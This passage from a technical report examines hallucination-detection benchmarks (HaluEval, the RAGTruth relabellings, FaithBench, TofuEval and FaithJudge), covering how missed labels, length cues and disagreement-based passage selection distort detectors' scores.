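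HaluEval's false answers are also noticeably longer than the right ones. A rule that flags every answer of more than 27 characters, regardless of the question, is correct on 93.3% of the question-answering items, 31 points better than ChatGPT. The best length rules for the conversations and summaries are weaker, at between 67% and 83%. The instruction probably contributed to the difference in length, because it allowed a false answer about five more words than the right one, and many right answers are only a word or two long. Length doesn't distinguish the two answers to the Royal Spa Centre question, which both have 12 characters.

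Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, tested another surface cue, how close an answer is to its question in an embedding model. Such models turn text into lists of numbers so that passages with similar wording and topics end up close together. Given a right and a false answer, his rule picks the one closer to the question as the right one. On a sample of 500 HaluEval questions, the rule succeeded for 88% to 97% of pairs, depending on the embedding model, where guessing would succeed for half. He then had one person answer 212 questions from memory without knowing the answers, and matched the right answers to that person's answers in length. The rule's success rate fell to between 69% and 78%.

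Marín attributes the difference to traces that an instruction to lie leaves in a model's text, but his own control casts doubt on this. When he prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write plausible false answers to the same 212 questions, the rule succeeded for 73% to 76% of pairs, about as often as it had with the person's answers. The difference therefore seems to come from how HaluEval was made, including the unequal lengths of its answers, and instructed errors in general may be much harder to spot. The comparison is also a limited guide to natural errors, since one person guessing from memory differs from a model working from a document.

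Length can help detect natural errors too. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer factual questions without a source and used GPT-4o-mini to label the answers as correct or incorrect. Simple statistics on answer length matched or beat more complex detectors, including one that samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings vary. In RAGTruth's question answering, the longest third of responses averages 0.87 hallucinated spans and the shortest third 0.21. The longest responses are also three or four times as long as the shortest, so most of the difference reflects the greater room for error in longer text. That explanation does not apply to HaluEval's pairs, because both answers respond to the same question and differ mainly in who wrote them.

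Developers still use invented errors because they are easy to produce and come with exact labels. LettuceDetect began with RAGTruth's natural errors, but *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) uses LettuceDetect's software to have a language model write false answers with the hallucinated words already marked. It then trains detectors on these answers for languages including Danish and Icelandic. Another recent benchmark inserts errors into correct answers about source code, tool output and structured documents. On its coding-agent portion, LettuceDetect's large model has a span F1 of 17%, compared with 59% on RAGTruth. General models prompted as judges reach at most 22%, while a model fine-tuned on the benchmark's own inserted errors reaches 60%.

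## Relabelling RAGTruth: errors the first annotators missed

RAGTruth's annotators had to find every error by reading. For summaries of CNN/DailyMail stories, a typical page held an article of about 650 words and six summaries of about 125 words each. Two teams have since reread answers from RAGTruth's test set and marked far more errors than the original labels contain. Because the answers came from the same 2023 models, this work shows how much a detector's score can change when only the labels change.

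### Two sets of new labels

Blue Guardrails, a company that sells a hallucination detector, published the smaller set, RAGTruth++, as *ragtruth-plus-plus*. It covers 408 test answers from question answering and summarization. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* that two annotators independently reviewed each answer and that the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865.

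That tenfold rise is hard to interpret, because annotators divide text differently. *Enoki* (2026) describes span labels as noisy and partly intuitive, with annotators often marking a whole phrase around a small error. One annotator may mark a faulty sentence as a single span, while another marks three spans within it. The share of answers with hallucinations depends less on these choices. It was originally 21% at most, since 86 spans can't belong to more than 86 answers. Yu and colleagues do not give the new share, but the scores they publish for three detectors are all consistent with 301 hallucinated answers, or 74%.

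Their own set, RAGTruth-Enhance, covers 2,675 of the 2,700 test answers, including the data-to-text task. A language model prompted to check the labels flagged 1,546 answers whose original labels differed from its own. Two of the paper's authors then reviewed each flagged answer independently and discussed their disagreements, after which they still disagreed on fewer than 0.5% of the cases. The other 1,129 answers kept their original labels. The team checked 70 of these at random and found more than 98% correctly labelled, so at most one label was wrong.

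The review marked at least one hallucinated span in 676 answers that originally had none, almost four in ten of those the first annotators had passed as faithful. Those annotators had missed these errors despite their high agreement with each other. The number of answers labelled as hallucinated rose to 1.68 times the original count, from about 35% of the test set to 59%, and the number of spans rose to 3.1 times the original count.

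The relabelling must also have removed a few hallucination labels, because the 676 additions alone would have raised the count to at least 1.71 times the original. Some 30 to 50 answers probably changed from hallucinated to faithful. *100% Elimination of Hallucinations on RAGTruth for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo* (Wood and Forbes, 2024) gives an example of a faithful answer that was labelled as hallucinated in the original corpus. The source dates the industrial revolution from the late 1700s to the early 1900s, the model wrote "late 18th and early 20th century", and the annotator marked an evident conflict.

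### Real errors or a stricter rule

Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 new spans into four types and a remainder of 366, and give an example of each type:

| Type | New spans | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalization | 1,367 | Turkey is the easiest place from which to enter Syria | Turkey is a common route to Syria for people joining a terrorist group |
| Numeric or logical inconsistency | 900 | An illness affected 100 people: 95 passengers and 5 crew | It affected 100 passengers and 5 crew |
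| Inference stated as fact | 621 | A fraternity suing a magazine would need to establish damages | The fraternity cannot demonstrate financial harm |
| Prior knowledge interference | 286 | The plaintiff is "Joe Doe" | The plaintiff is "John Doe" |

The passenger count and the plaintiff's name are errors under any labelling rule. Both fit Niu and colleagues' definition of an evident conflict, so their annotators should have marked them. The fraternity example is a more serious error because the answer presents an open legal question as settled. It fits the original definition of a subtle conflict.

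The sentence about Turkey is more debatable. If Turkey is the easiest way in, many people probably do use it, and a lenient reader would let the sentence pass. But Niu and colleagues' definition of subtle baseless information covers inferred details and commonly assumed facts, so marking the sentence only requires applying the existing rule more strictly. The relabelling paper gives just one example of the 1,367 generalizations, so it is unknown how many are of this kind.

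The new labels weaken the claim that the hallucinations of 2023 were mostly blatant. In the original test labels, subtle errors made up less than a tenth of the marked text. The relabelling adds 1,988 spans in the two new types closest to RAGTruth's subtle categories, generalizations and inferences stated as fact. That is more than the original annotators marked in the whole test set, which was about 1,700. Even if a third of these new labels are too harsh, the old generators made many subtle errors that the first annotators did not mark.

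The two relabellings also differ in how many hallucinations they found. Enhance has about 1,580 hallucinated answers. The original annotators had already marked 579 data-to-text answers, which leaves at most about 1,000 for the other two tasks, or under 60% of the answers in them. RAGTruth++ covers only those two tasks, and its annotators marked 74% of answers as hallucinated. Its 408 answers did not have an unusually high hallucination rate under the original labels, so it is more likely that its annotators were stricter or more thorough than the reviewers of Enhance. Neither set gives a precise rate of missed labels, though both suggest it is high.

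### How a missed label changes a score

When the annotators missed an error, a detector that flags it is scored as raising a false alarm, and one that passes it is scored as correct. The scores therefore favour detectors that find only the errors the annotators found over detectors that find more.

Missed errors can reverse a ranking of detectors. For example, 100 answers in roughly the proportions of Enhance would include 35 hallucinated answers labelled as such from the start, 24 hallucinated answers originally left unmarked, and 41 faithful answers. Suppose two hypothetical detectors, A and B, each catch 90% of the originally labelled errors and wrongly flag 10% of the faithful answers. They differ only on the unmarked errors, where A catches 80% and B catches 10%.

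| | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful detector, original labels | 90% | 64% | 77% |
| Blunt detector, original labels | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Careful detector, complete labels | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Blunt detector, complete labels | 57% | 90% | 74% |

The blunt detector leads by 13 points on the original labels but trails by 14 on complete labels, although neither detector's verdicts changed.

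Fine-tuning a detector on RAGTruth makes the problem worse because the detector can learn not to flag the kinds of error that the annotators missed, and the test labels then count those omissions as correct. Developers still report results on the original labels, as Kovács (2026) does for a fine-tuned model in *Beyond Document Grounding*.

### Detectors on the new labels

Yu and colleagues relabelled RAGTruth to test their own detector, RT4CHART. It uses a language model, GPT-4o mini by default, to split each sentence of an answer into separate claims. The model compares each claim with overlapping 25-sentence passages of the source and labels it as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. It then checks the claim again against the whole source. RT4CHART flags the answer if any claim lacks support.

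Yu and colleagues compared it with four other detectors. LettuceDetect is the small model fine-tuned on RAGTruth's original labels, and Vectara's commercial detector returns a consistency score. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with ten alternative answers to the same question, and MetaQA checks reworded versions of the answer. They adapted the last two to use only the supplied source. On RAGTruth++, they also prompted GPT-4o mini to mark hallucinated spans directly, without splitting the answer into claims.

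| RAGTruth++ (%) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 84.5 | 71.8 | 77.6 | 67 |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 80.8 | 98.3 | 88.7 | 66 |
| GPT-4o mini, single prompt | 86.1 | 63.0 | 72.7 | 67 |
| Vectara | 100.0 | 26.9 | 42.4 | 63 |
| LettuceDetect | 92.1 | 23.3 | 37.1 | 59 |
| MetaQA | 94.1 | 21.6 | 35.2 | 59 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 84.3 | 14.3 | 24.4 | 53 |
| Flagging every answer | 74 | 100 | 85 | 50 |

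| RAGTruth-Enhance (%) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 78.1 | 92.0 | 84.5 | 77 |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 66.3 | 99.2 | 79.5 | 63 |
| Vectara | 89.4 | 60.8 | 72.4 | 75 |
| LettuceDetect | 90.7 | 54.5 | 68.1 | 73 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 | 58 |
| MetaQA | 85.3 | 10.2 | 18.2 | 54 |
| Flagging every answer | 59 | 100 | 74 | 50 |

(The balanced accuracies and the bottom row of each table are calculated from the published figures, using 301 and about 1,580 hallucinated answers.)

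The paper reports that RT4CHART's F1 on RAGTruth++ is 83% higher than the best competing detector's. F1 is a poor measure here because so many answers are hallucinated that flagging every answer would give an F1 of 85%, higher than RT4CHART's. RT4CHART's balanced accuracy is higher than Vectara's by about 4 points on RAGTruth++ and 2 on Enhance. It catches many more hallucinations, but it also flags more than a third of the faithful answers. Splitting the answer into claims does not improve balanced accuracy over the single prompt, but it helps locate errors, raising span F1 from 8% to 40%.

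Vectara's detector achieved perfect precision on RAGTruth++ by flagging only about 81 of the 408 answers. Yu and colleagues used the company's recommended cut-off of 0.5, and every answer that scored below it was hallucinated. A higher cut-off would probably have caught more errors with few false positives, so the recall of 26.9% may be due more to the cut-off than to limits in the detector's ability to recognise hallucinations.

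LettuceDetect's recall of 23.3% on RAGTruth++ isn't directly comparable with the 78.1% its developers reported on the original labels, because the two figures come from different sets of answers. RAGTruth++ leaves out data-to-text writing, where errors are frequent and easier to catch. RT4CHART's F1 on Enhance is also higher in data-to-text (93%) than in question answering (81%) or summarization (74%).

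Enhance gives a much fairer comparison because it contains nearly all the answers behind the original score. On Enhance, LettuceDetect's precision rises from 80.4% to 90.7%, while its recall falls from 78.1% to 54.5%. Missed labels would produce this pattern. Judging from these figures, about half of LettuceDetect's apparent false alarms were correct, but it caught only roughly a fifth of the answers whose errors the first annotators had missed. Its balanced accuracy drops from 84% to 73%. This 11-point drop is approximate because Yu and colleagues do not say which of LettuceDetect's two sizes they ran. Still, it is as large as many of the gaps that researchers attribute to newer generators, even though the generators here are the same.

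For a judge that flags many answers, the correction can instead raise measured precision. On the original labels, GPT-4-turbo had a precision of 46.9%, with about 1,050 apparent false alarms. Up to 676 of those could be answers that Enhance now marks as hallucinated, which would raise the judge's precision to as much as 81%. That figure is an upper limit because Yu and colleagues did not rescore GPT-4-turbo, but it shows that an old corpus can understate a judge's accuracy as well as overstate it.

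A judge may correctly flag an answer for the wrong reason. When the task was to identify answers that contradict the source rather than just add to it, RT4CHART found only 41% of them on Enhance.

### The auditor's influence

The team that relabelled Enhance also built RT4CHART, the detector that scores best on it. RT4CHART also leads on RAGTruth++, which is a useful check because its labels come from a different group, Blue Guardrails. But Blue Guardrails has its own interest in the results, because evidence that older labels and detectors miss most errors helps to sell its detection product. In the company's *Hallucination Detection Comparison*, that product far outscores six competing tools. Yu and colleagues did not include it in their tests.

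People reviewed only the answers on which the auditor disagreed with the old label. Medical researchers call this design discrepancy analysis when they use it to evaluate a diagnostic test, and the review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says it is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. Suppose the original annotators missed 100 hallucinations and the auditor spots 70 of them. The reviewers add those 70, and the other 30 stay labelled as faithful. A detector that catches the same 70 will appear to catch every one. A detector that also catches 70 of the 100, but shares only 49 with the auditor, will appear to catch 70% and raise 21 false alarms.

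RT4CHART could benefit in this way, since it and the auditor both rely on prompted language models. In simulations, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found strong bias in the difference between two tests only when one test's errors closely tracked those of the reference standard and the other's did not. The original labels probably favour LettuceDetect for that reason, and the new ones may favour RT4CHART. RT4CHART's recall supports this suspicion, since it catches 89% of the hallucinated answers in question answering and 83% in summarization on Enhance, but only 72% on RAGTruth++, which draws on the same two tasks.

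The spot check limits how far the auditor could have distorted the labels. One mistake in 70 would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 8%, or 87 of the 1,129 unreviewed answers. That is far fewer than the 676 answers that gained their first label. The reviewers also seem to have done more than copy the detector's verdicts. Yu and colleagues admit that RT4CHART can miss shifts in certainty, where an answer leaves out the source's hedging, yet the reviewers added 621 spans for inferences stated as fact.

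It is less reassuring that the paper gives the same number, 1,546, both for the answers that the auditor flagged and for those whose labels differ between the old and new versions. If both uses are accurate, the reviewers changed every label that the auditor questioned. They may have been right each time, but people who see only flagged cases could also start to expect an error in every one. A blind review that mixed flagged and unflagged answers would have shown which explanation was correct.

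*LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth to three newer generators and uses Qwen2.5-32B to label unsupported spans, so its labels depend on how well that model detects them.

Yu and colleagues do not report the new labels separately for each model, so their results don't show whether the first annotators missed more errors in the better models' writing. The first annotators marked hallucinations in only 14% of GPT-4's answers across the corpus. If many of the 676 newly marked answers are GPT-4's, part of its apparent advantage over Llama 2 came from its errors being harder to see.

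## FaithBench: labelling the summaries on which detectors disagree

The relabelling of RAGTruth kept the old answers, whereas FaithBench has new labels on summaries from newer models. Bao and colleagues tested 20 combinations of detector and prompt on FaithBench, and 16 of them had a balanced accuracy between 50% and 60%. The team had chosen its passages because detectors disagreed about the summaries of them. Choosing passages this way lowers scores, so the low scores alone don't show that newer models make errors that are harder to catch.

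### Choosing the passages

Vectara, whose detector Yu and colleagues tested on RAGTruth++, runs a public leaderboard of how often language models hallucinate when they summarise short passages. Bao and colleagues, several of them Vectara staff, took FaithBench's passages and summaries from this leaderboard. About 63% of the leaderboard's passages come from XSumFaith, Polytope, SummEval and FRANK, four of the datasets pooled in AggreFact. The rest come from two fact-checking datasets, FEVER and VitaminC. The passages therefore predate ChatGPT, and only the summaries are new.

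FaithBench's summaries come from ten models in eight families. For most families, it uses the smallest model of the latest generation, because people use cheap models more than expensive ones. All were current in 2024 except GPT-3.5-Turbo, which also appears in RAGTruth.

Five detectors then assessed the summaries: Google's True-NLI and TrueTeacher, Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo prompted as judges. A summary counted as contested if the five disagreed, though the paper does not state how wide the split had to be. The team kept 115 passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries were contested. The leaderboard's collection has 1,000 documents, according to SourcePulse's *hallucination-leaderboard*, so roughly one passage in nine qualified.

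In a pilot on 30 summaries, the team found that some passages required knowledge of European sports terms and that others made no sense because their original compilers had introduced noise. Removing these left 80 passages, and the team later dropped five more that contained image captions or advertisements. The version presented at a conference in 2025 has the remaining 75 passages and 750 summaries. Bao and colleagues' preprint of October 2024 had 660 summaries, and the best detector in it, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of about 58%. The best in the conference version scored 62.31%. It was RAGAS, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check a summary claim by claim.

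All ten summaries of a chosen passage stayed in the set, so up to three in every ten may be uncontested. In one example from the data Bao and colleagues published, the passage gives the takings of the film *Poseidon* and a budget of $160 million, which Mistral-7B's summary calls the "production budget". Every detector with a score in the data passed the summary, but two annotators labelled it a contradiction, reasoning that a film's budget may also cover other costs, such as distribution.

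### Four labels and two rounds

Eleven people labelled the summaries. About half were graduate students and the others machine learning engineers, and half had published research on hallucination. Each summary had at least two readers, and most had a third. When a reader selected words in the summary, the labelling tool highlighted the sentences in the passage closest in meaning, which should have reduced oversights like those found in RAGTruth.

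The annotators marked each doubtful span and gave it one of three labels. A summary with no marked spans is consistent.

| Label | Meaning | Passage | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Contradicts the passage, or adds something that neither the passage nor general knowledge supports | The Earth was believed flat | The Earth was flat |
| Questionable | Readers may differ on whether it is a hallucination | The train arrived 2 hours 45 minutes behind schedule | The train was nearly 3 hours late |
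| Benign | Goes beyond the passage, but common sense or general knowledge supports it | Tesla's Model S is sold for $79k | Model S is made by Tesla |
| Consistent | The passage supports everything | The train arrived 2 hours 45 minutes behind schedule | The train was 165 minutes late |

(The consistent example is invented. The others come from the paper, with the questionable one reworded.)

The line between benign and unwanted hallucinations is hard to apply. One passage names the director and screenwriters of *Finding Dory* without calling it a film. A summary that calls it a film has a benign hallucination, because a reader can reasonably infer this. Another passage reports 77,984 confirmed cases across all provinces of China as of 22 February 2020. A summary that calls them cases of "the disease" has an unwanted hallucination, because the passage does not mention a disease. The two inferences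 are about equally safe, but a judge that passes both summaries is wrong about the second.

The annotators first worked alone and then discussed their disagreements, though they could keep a label if they were confident in it. Krippendorff's alpha in the first round was sometimes as low as 0. The figures that Bao and colleagues report are much higher, presumably because they describe the labels after discussion:

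- 0.749 for consistent against unwanted
- 0.679 for consistent, benign and unwanted as three classes
- 0.582 when benign joins consistent, with questionable and unwanted as the other two classes

To score detectors, FaithBench counts unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated, and benign and consistent ones as faithful. The paper gives no alpha for this two-way split, and the closest figure, 0.582, is below the 0.667 needed even for tentative conclusions.

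Each summary takes the most severe label that any annotator gave to any part of it. Under this rule, 424 summaries are unwanted, 77 questionable, 74 benign and 175 consistent. Counting the first two groups as hallucinated and the other two as faithful gives 501 hallucinated summaries and 249 faithful ones. These counts follow from the published rates for each generator. Tamber and colleagues instead required a majority of annotators to support a label, which gives 463 hallucinated summaries, so a single annotator's dissent has a limited effect on the totals. They also report some erroneous annotations in FaithBench but do not say how many.

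### An older model among the best

| Summaries (%) | Unwanted | Unwanted or questionable | Unwanted, questionable or benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40 | 53 | 67 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44 | 53 | 61 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48 | 55 | 68 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 48 | 61 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53 | 67 | 77 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 56 | 64 | 69 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Command-R | 68 | 84 | 92 |
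| Mistral-7B | 69 | 77 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73 | 79 | 85 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo, the oldest of the ten, nearly ties with GPT-4o for the lowest rate of unwanted summaries under the scoring rule (44% against 40%, a difference of three summaries), and it has the lowest rate if benign additions also count. Newer models in this set do not hallucinate less as a group, and the worst four are all small or inexpensive models from 2024. The choice of rule can change a model's rank considerably. Claude-3.5-Sonnet ties for third on unwanted hallucinations but falls to seventh when benign ones count, because 21% of its summaries contain benign additions but nothing worse.

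These rates are a poor guide to how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use. In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues' annotators found hallucinations in 6% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's summaries, while the figure in FaithBench is 53%. The two projects may have used different versions of the model, but most of the nearly ninefold difference must come from FaithBench's choice of passages and stricter labels.

Some of the passages were unusual before any detector was run, because the leaderboard includes passages written to trick models into hallucinating, for instance by joining facts about two people in the same profession. One puts a sentence about the song "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure next to a sentence about James Taylor's album *Hourglass*, and GPT-4o wrote that the song features on the album. Another describes Brad Wilk, the drummer of Rage Against the Machine, then adds a line about Rage, a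 German heavy metal band. Mistral-7B treated the two bands as one and wrote that the passage was wrong.

Many passages are also short. The median is 184 words, compared with about 650 for a typical CNN/DailyMail article in RAGTruth. Some generators hallucinated more on the shorter passages. Bao and colleagues examined a sample of these summaries and found that the models often added details that were hard to verify even with outside knowledge.

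### What the detectors missed

A detector can score near 50% balanced accuracy by passing almost every summary, flagging almost every summary, or guessing. The paper does not report recall and specificity, but readers can calculate them from the label counts and the published balanced accuracy and macro-averaged F1.

| | Used to select passages | Balanced accuracy (%) | Recall (%) | Specificity (%) |
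|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-NLI | Yes | 51.0 | 4 | 98 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Yes | 52.0 | 9 | 95 |
| TrueTeacher | Yes | 52.9 | 15 | 91 |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | Yes | 56.2 | 16 | 96 |
| AlignScore-large | No | 52.0 | 14 | 90 |
| MiniCheck-DeBERTa | No | 55.2 | 70 | 41 |
| o3-mini, simple prompt | No | 58.9 | 21 | 96 |
| TruLens with GPT-4o | No | 61.1 | 34 | 88 |
| o1-mini, simple prompt | No | 61.2 | 26 | 96 |
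| RAGAS with GPT-4o | No | 62.3 | 47 | 78 |

(GPT-3.5-Turbo, the fifth detector used in selection, has no published score.)

Most of these detectors pass nearly every summary rather than guessing at random, and they miss the great majority of those that people labelled as hallucinated. True-NLI caught 18 of the 501 hallucinated summaries. GPT-4o caught 80 and raised nine false alarms, so it rarely flags a summary but is usually right when it does.

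Bao and colleagues stress that the hallucinations that detectors missed most often were unwanted ones, the worst kind. For nine of 13 detectors, more than 70% of all mistakes were unwanted summaries that the detector passed as consistent. But 85% of the hallucinated summaries are unwanted, so a detector that missed every kind at the same rate would show much the same pattern.

MiniCheck-DeBERTa fails in the opposite way. It caught 70% of the hallucinated summaries but also flagged 59% of the faithful ones. The labelling rule explains part of this false-positive rate, because it counts benign summaries as faithful. The published shares of the detector's errors imply that it flagged at least three-quarters of the benign summaries. If benign summaries counted as hallucinated, its balanced accuracy would be between 60% and 66%.

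The judges' scores also depended on the prompt. Bao and colleagues tried a simple request for a verdict and a longer prompt, taken from Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, that asks for reasoning first. The longer prompt lowered the scores of all four OpenAI models they tested. They suggest that the models hallucinate while reasoning and mislead themselves. GPT-4o's change can be described more simply as greater leniency. With the longer prompt, it caught 26 hallucinated summaries instead of 80 and passed 247 faithful ones instead of 240. Leniency leads to many errors on this set because two-thirds of the summaries are labelled hallucinated.

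RAGAS scores best on whole summaries but drops to 50% when it has to identify the sentence with the error. TruLens, which also breaks the summary into parts, drops to 50% as well. Both may have flagged summaries for the wrong reason, or the scoring may have been unfair to them, because it passed every sentence they did not explicitly check. MiniCheck-DeBERTa is the best detector of faulty sentences, at 58%.

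Strict labels can explain only part of the low recall. If a third of the 501 summaries labelled as hallucinated were acceptable, and GPT-4o had flagged none of those, its recall on the remaining 334 would still be only 24%. Even when Tamber and colleagues later left out the questionable and benign summaries, no detector working without labelled examples exceeded 69%.

### What disagreement does to a score

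Five hypothetical detectors are each right on 80% of summaries, whether hallucinated or faithful, and their errors are independent. If the summaries are grouped by how the five split, the detectors' accuracy differs greatly between groups, even though the detectors and generators are the same.

| Split | Share of summaries | Average accuracy of the five |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 32.8% | 99.9% |
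| 4–1 | 41.6% | 79.1% |
| 3–2 | 25.6% | 56.0% |
| All summaries | 100% | 80.0% |

In a 3–2 split, the three detectors that agree are right 80% of the time, and the other two are right the remaining 20%. Each detector is therefore right in 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of these cases. If 4–1 splits also count as contested, the figure is 70%.

When five detectors split 3–2 on a summary, either two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy on such summaries must be near 50%, between 40% and 60%. This is true however good the detectors are and whichever model wrote the summaries, including the summarizers of 2018.

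If errors are independent, the effect is limited to the detectors used to select the passages. A sixth detector that is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the other five's, would still be right on 80% of the 3–2 splits. Selection with independent errors does not explain FaithBench's scores, because AlignScore and MiniCheck were not used to choose the passages, yet their five versions average 52%, compared with 53% for the four selecting detectors with published scores.

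The detectors used for selection also do worse than the example assumes. Together, the four in the table caught at most 217 of the 501 hallucinated summaries, so all four missed at least 284. If they had 80% recall and independent errors, all four would miss only about one contested hallucination in 500, so real detectors evidently tend to miss the same summaries.

The selection of passages is also puzzling, because at least 525 of the 750 summaries were contested, but at most 265 can be 3–2 splits on these verdicts. A 3–2 split needs at least two flags, GPT-3.5-Turbo can supply only one, and the other four detectors flagged 265 summaries in total, counting repeats. Either a single dissent was enough to make a summary contested, with GPT-3.5-Turbo often the only detector to flag it, or the team selected passages with different prompts or cut-offs from those it later used for scoring. Tamber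 and colleagues report that the selection prompt asked the judges for step-by-step reasoning, which supports the second explanation. If lone dissents were common, the filter favoured summaries that most detectors passed, and those detectors would naturally have low recall wherever the dissenter was right.

### Shared weaknesses or harder errors

The low scores of outside detectors have two main possible explanations. All the detectors may share weaknesses that the filter exposed, or the newer generators may make errors that are harder to detect. Shared weaknesses alone can produce scores like FaithBench's, even if the generators stay the same.

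In another version of the example, three-quarters of the summaries are easy, and each detector is right on 90% of them. The other quarter are hard, and each detector is right on 50% of them. Overall accuracy is still 80%, but 3–2 splits are much more common among the hard summaries (62.5%) than among the easy ones (8.1%), so the hard quarter supplies 72% of the splits. The five detectors used for selection are right on 52% of the split summaries. A sixth detector, not used for selection, is right on only 61%, because most of the split summaries are hard.

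Experiments on other language tasks show the same effect in real models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, took existing test sets and removed the examples that a chosen model found easy, repeating this for 18 models. In one of the sets, MNLI, models must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45% on the remaining examples, although the sentences and labels were unchanged. Guessing gives 33%, so even models that were not used for filtering lost most of their advantage over guessing, as FaithBench's outside detectors may have done.

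The same experiments give reasons to distrust rankings on a filtered set. Phang and colleagues found that the order of the models changed with the choice of filter, and that the model used as the filter usually fell several places. Filtering also kept more of the examples on which human annotators disagreed. Tamber and colleagues similarly say that the detectors used to select FaithBench's passages may score worse on it than they otherwise would. The near-zero agreement in some of FaithBench's first-round labelling is also consistent with filtering favouring examples that annotators dispute, and a detector cannot score well on examples where careful readers do not know the right answer.

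The passages themselves seem to be one source of the difficulty, because FaithBench included a passage only if at least seven different generators produced contested summaries of it. If 3–2 splits fell at random on 25.6% of summaries, only about four passages in 1,000 would have seven or more. The team kept 115 passages. A looser definition of disagreement would explain some of the gap, and passages that mix up two people or two bands probably explain some too.

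None of this rules out errors that are harder to detect. Applying the same filter to older summaries would be a fairer test, and it is possible because most of the leaderboard's passages come from datasets that already contain summaries by older models. Another useful test, within FaithBench, is whether detectors miss more of GPT-4o's errors than of GPT-3.5-Turbo's on the same passages. The paper reports detector scores only for all ten generators together, but Bao and colleagues published the generator's name and several detector scores with each summary, so anyone can make this comparison. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo each have 40 hallucinated summaries, so the comparison would reveal only a large difference.

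### From contested passages to all passages

A company that runs a judge on all its output needs the judge's accuracy on uncontested passages as well. If w is the share of summaries that belong to contested passages, plain accuracy combines as

overall accuracy = w × accuracy on contested passages + (1 − w) × accuracy on the others

Balanced accuracy cannot be combined this way, because hallucinations are concentrated in the contested part. Combining it requires weighting recall by the number of hallucinated summaries in each part and specificity by the number of faithful ones.

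The following example uses 1,000 summaries, 115 of which come from contested passages. For those 115, it assumes the same share of hallucinations as in FaithBench and a judge that performs as GPT-4o did. For the other 885, it assumes that about 10% contain hallucinations and that the judge has 80% recall and 90% specificity.

| | Contested passages | Other passages | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated summaries | 77 | 88 | 165 |
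| Faithful summaries | 38 | 797 | 835 |
| Recall | 16% | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 96% | 90% | 90% |
| Plain accuracy | 42% | 89% | 84% |
| Balanced accuracy | 56% | 85% | 70% |

Weighting the two balanced accuracies by the number of summaries would give 82%, which is 12 points too high. The contested passages account for 12% of the summaries but 47% of the hallucinations, so they lower recall sharply and barely change plain accuracy. A judge can be right on 84% of all summaries and still miss half the hallucinations.

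The result depends heavily on the invented figures in the middle column. Bao and colleagues labelled only passages that had passed the filter, and they caution that their rankings of generators and detectors may not hold for all summaries. To get real figures, people would have to label a random sample of the other passages, and most of those labels would confirm verdicts on which the detectors already agree.

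## FaithJudge: the same judges on four corpora, and a judge given labelled examples

Tamber and colleagues tested seven fine-tuned detectors and six prompted language models on FaithBench and on three corpora of text from older generators, which helps show how unusual FaithBench's scores are. They then built FaithJudge, a judge that sees how people labelled other models' summaries of the same article.

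### TofuEval, a corpus of meetings and interviews

Three of the four corpora were described earlier: AggreFact's newest split, RAGTruth's summaries and FaithBench. The fourth is half of *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author as AggreFact, Liyan Tang. *TofuEval* used transcripts of 50 broadcast interviews and 50 city council meetings, each between 800 and 1,200 words long. Five models from 2023 (GPT-3.5-Turbo, Vicuna-7B and three sizes of WizardLM) summarised each transcript on three chosen topics. Professional linguists then labelled every sentence of the summaries, and a summary counted as hallucinated if any sentence in it was unsupported.

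Some of the errors are subtle. One summary says that a trial is "set to begin" on Monday, when the transcript says it will resume. Another says that a judge "has allowed" students to graduate, when the source says only that the ruling could allow it.

The linguists also separated main topics from marginal ones that a transcript barely covers. GPT-4's scores as a judge differed widely between the two:

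| GPT-4's balanced accuracy on whole summaries (%) | Main topics | Marginal topics |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 63.7 | 78.9 |
| Council meetings | 74.7 | 83.1 |

The generators, labelling rules and judge are the same in all four cells, yet the scores span 19 points. Tang and colleagues suggest that scores differ between topics because the kinds of error differ. When a transcript contained little about a topic, most of the generators added outside information, which detectors catch fairly well. Summaries of main topics contained less outside information.

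### Scores on the four corpora

The table gives balanced accuracy on whole summaries and the approximate date of the generators. The first four rows are general models given a step-by-step prompt by Luo, Xie and Ananiadou, and the rest are fine-tuned detectors.

| Balanced accuracy (%) | AggreFact, newest split (2020) | RAGTruth summaries (2023) | TofuEval meetings (2023) | FaithBench (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
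| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini-high | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 78.4 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.2 | 81.3 | 73.6 | 58.8 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
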